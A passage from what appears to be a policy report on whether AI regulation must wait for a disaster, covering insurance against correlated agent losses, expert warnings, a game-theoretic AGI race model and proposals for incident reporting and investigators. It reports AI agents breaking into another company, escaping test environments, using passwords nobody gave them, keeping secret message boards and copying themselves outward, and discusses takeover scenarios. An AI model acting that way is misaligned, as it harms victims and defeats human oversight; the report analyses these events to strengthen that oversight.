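Insurance costs more when many firms could suffer losses at the same time. In the earlier example, 10,000 firms each have a 5% chance of losing $200,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer can charge each firm slightly more than its average loss of $10,000. If the losses all happen together, those premiums cover only $100 million of a $2 billion loss, and investors have to put up the other $1.9 billion. An 8% return for those investors would cost $152 million a year, raising the price of cover from $10,000 to about $25,200 per firm, before the insurer's own expenses. Many firms would refuse to pay that, and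 many insurers would rather exclude the risk or limit their total payout.

### Can insurers force precautions before a disaster?

Insurers have made customers reduce risks before, without a new law. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent inspectors to examine the boilers it insured, and factory owners who wanted cover had to fix the problems the inspectors found. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, cyber insurers began refusing to cover customers who didn't require a second proof of identity at login.

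The same method could work for the landscaper. Suppose a separate backup, at $2,000 a year, would cut the chance of a $200,000 loss from 5% to 1%. The expected loss falls by $8,000, so the backup would be worth buying if the insurer passed on even half of that as a discount. But the insurer must be able to check that the backup exists and that the agent can't delete it, which a scan from outside won't show. An exclusion should also encourage care, since the firm then bears the whole loss, but the owner of a small firm may not find out about it until the insurer denies a claim.

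In both examples, insurers acted only after losses. Boilers had been exploding for half a century by 1866, and cyber insurers tightened their terms after paying many claims. But a run of medium-sized claims was enough, without a famous catastrophe, because an insurer sees the total even when each loss is too small to make the news. That makes insurance a plausible way to prevent more accidents like PocketOS, where the remedies are cheap and well known.

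Insurance is a much weaker check on a shared fault or on tests inside an AI company. A landscaper can keep a better backup but can't inspect the model its agent runs on. An insurer's influence over the developer depends on whether the developer needs the insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover for AI risks of up to $300 million, though one of its sources said the real figure was far lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the threshold for large-scale harm, and a company that can raise billions from investors can keep testing without insurance. By contrast, federal law has required the owners of American nuclear plants to carry insurance as a condition of running a reactor since 1957, although the same law limits what they would have to pay after an accident.

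## Does regulation have to wait for a disaster?

Congress passed that nuclear insurance law 22 years before the accident at Three Mile Island, so legislators can act before a disaster, at least when the industry gets something in return. Many people who follow AI doubt that governments will do the same for AI agents. They tend to treat three claims as one: that governments will not regulate AI until a disaster happens, that it is reasonable to wait for one, and that people should hope for one. Someone can believe the first claim and reject the other two. A doctor may expect a patient to quit smoking only after a heart attack, but would still raise the subject now and would not wish for the heart attack.

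### Who expects a disaster, and who wants one

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has done the most to publicise the idea. Speaking in Delhi in early 2026, he said the head of an AI company had told him privately that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. In the remarks quoted in NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell is reporting that executive's opinion, but the article presents Russell himself as believing that nothing else could jolt world leaders into acting. Russell went on to ask governments to set acceptable levels of risk.

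Russell does not think governments should wait. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports that in February he called it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He also explained why an executive might see a disaster as the best case. Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to "disarm", but a company that slowed down alone would lose its position to competitors, and its investors would replace its chief executive.

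Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, expects the disaster soon. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he told the Guardian in November 2026, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout" Caused by AI*. He has in mind AI agents, acting alone or for criminals, attacking energy systems in a way that cuts power for a long time or brings down the financial system. He repeated the warning later that month, as Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. But he said only that such a disaster "may be enough" to make people pay attention, and he did not say that only a disaster could.

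Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, instead compares a possible AI disaster to that of the Hindenburg, an airship that burned in front of film cameras in 1937. Public interest in airships never recovered. Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster* reports his fear that the same could happen to AI after, for example, a deadly software update for self-driving cars. According to RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), he expects a failure of this kind because companies are rushing products to market. His warning is about a loss of confidence, so it is little help in judging whether a disaster would bring new rules. The comparison is also imperfect, because airship passengers could soon cross the Atlantic by aeroplane, whereas firms that rely on AI have no obvious replacement and would probably just switch to another company's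 model.

Some people openly wish for a warning shot. The essay *Warning shots* argues that "we need a single event" to force a change of course, and AI safety campaigners say colleagues have told them they can only hope for one. Other campaigners find this callous because they took up the cause to prevent disasters.

The full argument for waiting has four premises:

1. Governments do not restrain a powerful industry on forecasts alone.
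2. Only visible harm creates the demand for restraint.
3. The disaster will come while there is still time to prevent something worse.
4. The response will address the real cause.

The prediction that governments will need a disaster before they act depends only on the premises about forecasts and visible harm. Waiting for a disaster makes sense only if two more premises are also true, that it comes in time and that it leads to the right response. If each of the four premises independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%.

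### Laws that came before the harm

Institutions do ignore forecasts. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* cites the mounting evidence of bad mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis and the analyses predicting that a tsunami could overwhelm Fukushima's defences. Acting on such warnings looks costly or alarmist until the harm arrives. But anyone who looks for examples among past disasters will find only the warnings that were correct and ignored. Warnings that governments acted on are harder to remember because no disaster followed.

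The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Act took effect in stages from August 2024 and bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It also lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model. Some harm had already occurred in Europe, though. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because its tax authority, relying partly on an automated risk-scoring system, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

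California's SB 53 is a better test, because it concerns catastrophes that have never happened. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, before any of the 2026 incidents. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report certain incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. California therefore adopted disclosure rules based on predicted harms, but not stronger controls.

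Laws that weren't prompted by a disaster may also be easier to weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months. Bove reports that the Trump administration has tried to scrap most state-level AI rules.

Governments do sometimes restrain powerful industries on the basis of a forecast. In one of the clearest examples, pressure from the same administration led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily in June 2026, although there had been no disaster. The Montreal Protocol has lasted longer. Governments signed it before the science was settled, but the industry had a substitute to sell. Governments have rarely imposed limits that were both lasting and expensive because of a forecast.

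### Does somebody have to get hurt first?

In polls taken before July 2026, large majorities of Americans wanted rules for AI, which suggests that demand for regulation can arise without visible harm. That demand lacked urgency, since few voters ranked AI among their top issues. A disaster could make it more urgent, but job losses might too.

Opponents of waiting also argue that AI differs from earlier dangers. Politicians could put off a drug law because a bad medicine was unlikely to kill them. A superintelligent AI that turned on humanity would kill politicians along with everybody else. Leaders who believed this would treat AI like a hostile army and would not wait for it to attack. Governments similarly took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one.

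The nuclear example is less encouraging than it sounds, because leaders understood the danger and still raced to build nuclear weapons, even after seeing the ruins of Hiroshima. When Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, the United States eventually responded by building one first. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan to abolish nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on whether inspections or disarmament should come first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

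Leaders would also have to believe a forecast that experts dispute, and many people change their minds about a danger only when something makes it vivid. Fiction can do this. In 1983 President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles, though the film was only one of many influences.

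A fairly small harm can also lead to a new institution. In 1988 a graduate student released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, and it spread much faster than intended. It disrupted thousands of machines but killed nobody. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* recounts that the worm stunned the US military's research agency and led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. The team could give advice and coordinate a response but had no power to make rules. The reform was inexpensive, and no powerful company had a reason to fight it.

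Demand for rules can therefore arise without a disaster, but passing an expensive rule over determined opposition might still require one.

### Would the disaster come in time?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the most pessimistic about whether a disaster would warn us in time. It argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any disaster we survived would have to come from a much weaker system. The damage would not grow in proportion to the danger either, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. People might also get used to the warnings if agents tried only a little harder to escape each year, and fail to react before an attempt succeeded.

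The July attack is some evidence against this. The agents were far from superintelligent, yet they broke into another company and left a detailed record of how and why they did it. We should expect this if AI systems become able to cause serious trouble well before they become able to hide it. But Ajeya Cotra fears that this may have been the last clear early warning.

Whether regulation can wait for a disaster depends largely on what it is meant to prevent. For large-scale harm as this report defines it, a first disaster leaves plenty of time to prevent the next. A hospital attack that killed sixty people would be terrible, but governments could still act the following day. An AI takeover like the one Cotra describes, however, could become irreversible long before anyone notices.

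Governments also need time to respond. Suppose the disaster that Hinton predicts happens in July 2027. If Congress acted as quickly as it did after the Elixir deaths, it would pass a law about eight months later, in March 2028. If most of that law's measures took 18 months to take effect, as most of those in the SAFE AI Act would, they would start in September 2029. By then, the agents would be more than two years newer than the ones that caused the disaster.

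### Would the response fix the right problem?

People who want an AI Chernobyl should remember that the treaties that followed the real one did not make reactors safer.

COVID-19 is another discouraging precedent. Before the pandemic, some specialists already worried about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious to study them. Scientists could not rule out that a leak had caused the pandemic. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even a remote chance that one had should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since few researchers do them and the benefits have been negligible. As of August 2025 the research continued largely unrestricted worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The issue had also become more political, which may have made a ban harder to pass.

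A company could use an AI disaster to argue for more powerful AI. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a weapon, its developer could say that the trick worked because the model was not clever enough to see through it. *The current bottleneck is political will* argues that a similar problem arose without a disaster in 2026, when Fable 5 briefly drew attention but policymakers were still worried about "the wrong risks". Its author runs a think tank that works on the problem and admits to having a stake in the argument.

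Finding the true cause may not be enough either. In 1967 a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a ground rehearsal. NASA's engineers knew every part of the spacecraft and traced the fire to a probable fault in a wire near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. But when an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning what inside the model produced it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI developers to alchemists who watched their colleagues go mad but did not know that mercury was the poison.

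That comparison goes too far for ordinary accidents. Investigators of the July attack could explain much of what the agents did by reading the agents' written reasoning, and a company can cut off an agent's internet access without understanding how its model works. The comparison is more convincing for a future system that conceals its reasoning.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that if enough politicians were already prepared to ban superintelligence, they could use a minor AI accident to justify the ban, even if the accident had not involved superintelligence. Similarly, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq had not carried them out.

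These doubts make it hard to defend hoping for a disaster. People would certainly die, and any benefit would depend on the timing, on investigators finding the cause and on somebody having the right plan ready. A campaigner who seems to welcome deaths will also have trouble persuading anyone afterwards.

### Why a shared danger may not slow a race

Even a government that drew the right lesson might not act on it if it thought a rival country would press ahead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model of such a race to argue that warning shots will fail. Two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. Whichever deploys it first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their average payoffs are:

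leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of the AGI, and S is the follower's share of that value. π is the probability that the AGI is safe, which Tan assumes rises with time spent on safety research. D is the damage each country suffers if the AGI is unsafe, and I is what the leader spends to deploy it.

A country wants to go first if leading pays better than following. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's gives:

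advantage of leading = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Both countries suffer the expected damage, (1 − π)D, whoever deploys the AGI, so it cannot affect which of them would rather go first. As long as S is less than half, each country wants to lead once V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

A country with no rival would be more careful. It would deploy only if the leader's payoff were above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). This threshold rises with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region" because countries in it race even though each expects to lose by racing.

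Suppose an AGI is worth $4 trillion, costs $1 trillion to deploy and has an 80% chance of being safe, and the follower gets none of its value. The table shows the payoffs in trillions of dollars.

| Damage to each country if the AGI is unsafe | Leader | Follower | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | −1.8 | −4 | 2.2 |
| 40 | −5.8 | −8 | 2.2 |

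With damage of $20 trillion, both countries lose on average, but the leader loses less. They race if the AGI is worth more than $1.25 trillion, while a country without a rival would hold back until it was worth $6.25 trillion. If the damage doubles to $40 trillion, the threshold for a country without a rival rises to $11.25 trillion, but the threshold for racing stays at $1.25 trillion.

Tan concludes that a disaster will not slow the race to build AGI if its only effect is to make leaders expect more damage. It could even speed the race up. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. By that estimate, going first reduces the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. This adds $2 trillion to the value of going first if a catastrophe would cause $20 trillion in damage, and $4 trillion if it would cause $40 trillion. Tan calls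 this added value the "saviour premium", and sees the same reasoning in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified their companies' work.

### What the race model depends on

The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy an AGI anyway. Tan doesn't consider the payoff if neither country deploys one, which is zero for each. With damage of $20 trillion, zero is better than the leader's loss of $1.8 trillion, so a country that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. With damage of $5 trillion, it would deploy even then, because the leader gains $1.2 trillion. A disaster that raised both countries' damage estimates from $5 trillion to $20 trillion would therefore make both prefer to call off the race, provided each could check that the other had stopped.

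Tan acknowledges a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the countries in the RAND model choose before the race begins, whereas in Tan's model the race is already under way. That explains why the results differ, but we can't tell from the algebra which model fits the United States and China. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The agreement doesn't limit either of them, but it suggests that they have not given up on coordination.

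A disaster could also change π, the probability that an AGI is safe. Tan considers a warning shot that makes leaders expect more damage, but an accident in which people lost control of an AI would also be evidence that AI is hard to control. Unlike D, π does not cancel out. In the example, leaders start out believing that an AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the advantage of leading disappears if their estimate falls below 25%. A disaster would have to be very strong evidence to lower it that far.

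The result also depends on the winner taking nearly all the value. If the follower got half, neither country would gain by going first. So far, AI companies that released a powerful model some months after a competitor have still found customers, though an AGI might give its owner a much larger lead. Tan also assumes that a catastrophe would hurt both countries equally, and leaves unequal damage for later work. According to Tan, the cancellation still holds with more than two players.

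Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make the leader put up a deposit that it would lose if it deployed an AGI without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice D, or $40 trillion in the example, to make the leader take account of the damage to both countries, and admits that nobody could pay it. But in Tan's equation, the leader loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If the leader lost it simply for skipping the certificate, as in the written proposal, $8 trillion would have the same effect. The other way is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need a guaranteed 44% of the value. Somebody would have to enforce either method against a superpower. Smaller deposits would still discourage some unsafe deployments, and would be more practical for companies under one government.

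Tan's model is about AGI and applies much less to ordinary rogue agents. An attack on a hospital does not harm two rival countries equally. A country also gives up little in a race by making its companies report agents' secret message boards or keep backups under a separate key. And a government can bind every company within its borders at once, which would solve the problem Russell described, that chief executives cannot slow down alone. The model gives us reason to doubt that a disaster would stop AGI development, but little reason to doubt that governments could pass basic safety rules without one.

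### What to have ready

Preparing regulation now is worthwhile whether or not governments need a disaster before they act. A finished draft lets them act sooner if they can do so beforehand, and otherwise affects what they do in the weeks after a disaster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the essay that the eight-condition checklist comes from, also concludes that policymakers should not wait for a warning shot.

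The three bills in Congress are a start on the drafts. Legislators could also pass conditional rules now that would take effect only if a specified event occurred, such as an agent copying itself to outside computers without permission. A legislator who thinks the forecasts are exaggerated gives up little by voting for a rule that will apply only if they come true. An inspector has to be able to establish quickly that the triggering event has occurred, and the event has to come well before the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Tan makes a similar point about the deposit, that nobody would be left to collect a penalty due only after human extinction.

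The permanent investigators that *Policy Shock* recommends would be useful for AI too. If an agent crashed the records systems of forty hospitals, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time somebody connected the cases, the public might have lost interest. A team with a legal right to copy companies' records could look for a common cause in the first few days. The law should also make developers preserve the exact version of the model involved, because they may retire or retrain it within weeks. The investigators would also need their own computing power and practice at reading agents' transcripts.

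Reporting duties are the preparation most likely to let governments regulate without waiting for a disaster. If the duties covered near misses, a regulator could regularly publish figures on how often agents break out of their test environments or use passwords that nobody gave them. A steep rise could then prompt new rules before anyone was hurt. A government could start with a standard reporting form and a voluntary scheme while the legislature debated penalties.

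Someone also has to be able to respond when an incident happens. The GW Regulatory Studies Center recommends investing early in monitoring, red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses) and agreed procedures for containing a problem before it spreads. Officials could rehearse the response with cloud companies, AI developers and hospitals, and settle in advance who can order an agent's accounts closed and how to reach that person at night. The rehearsal should include a weekend, since the agents attacked Hugging Face on one.
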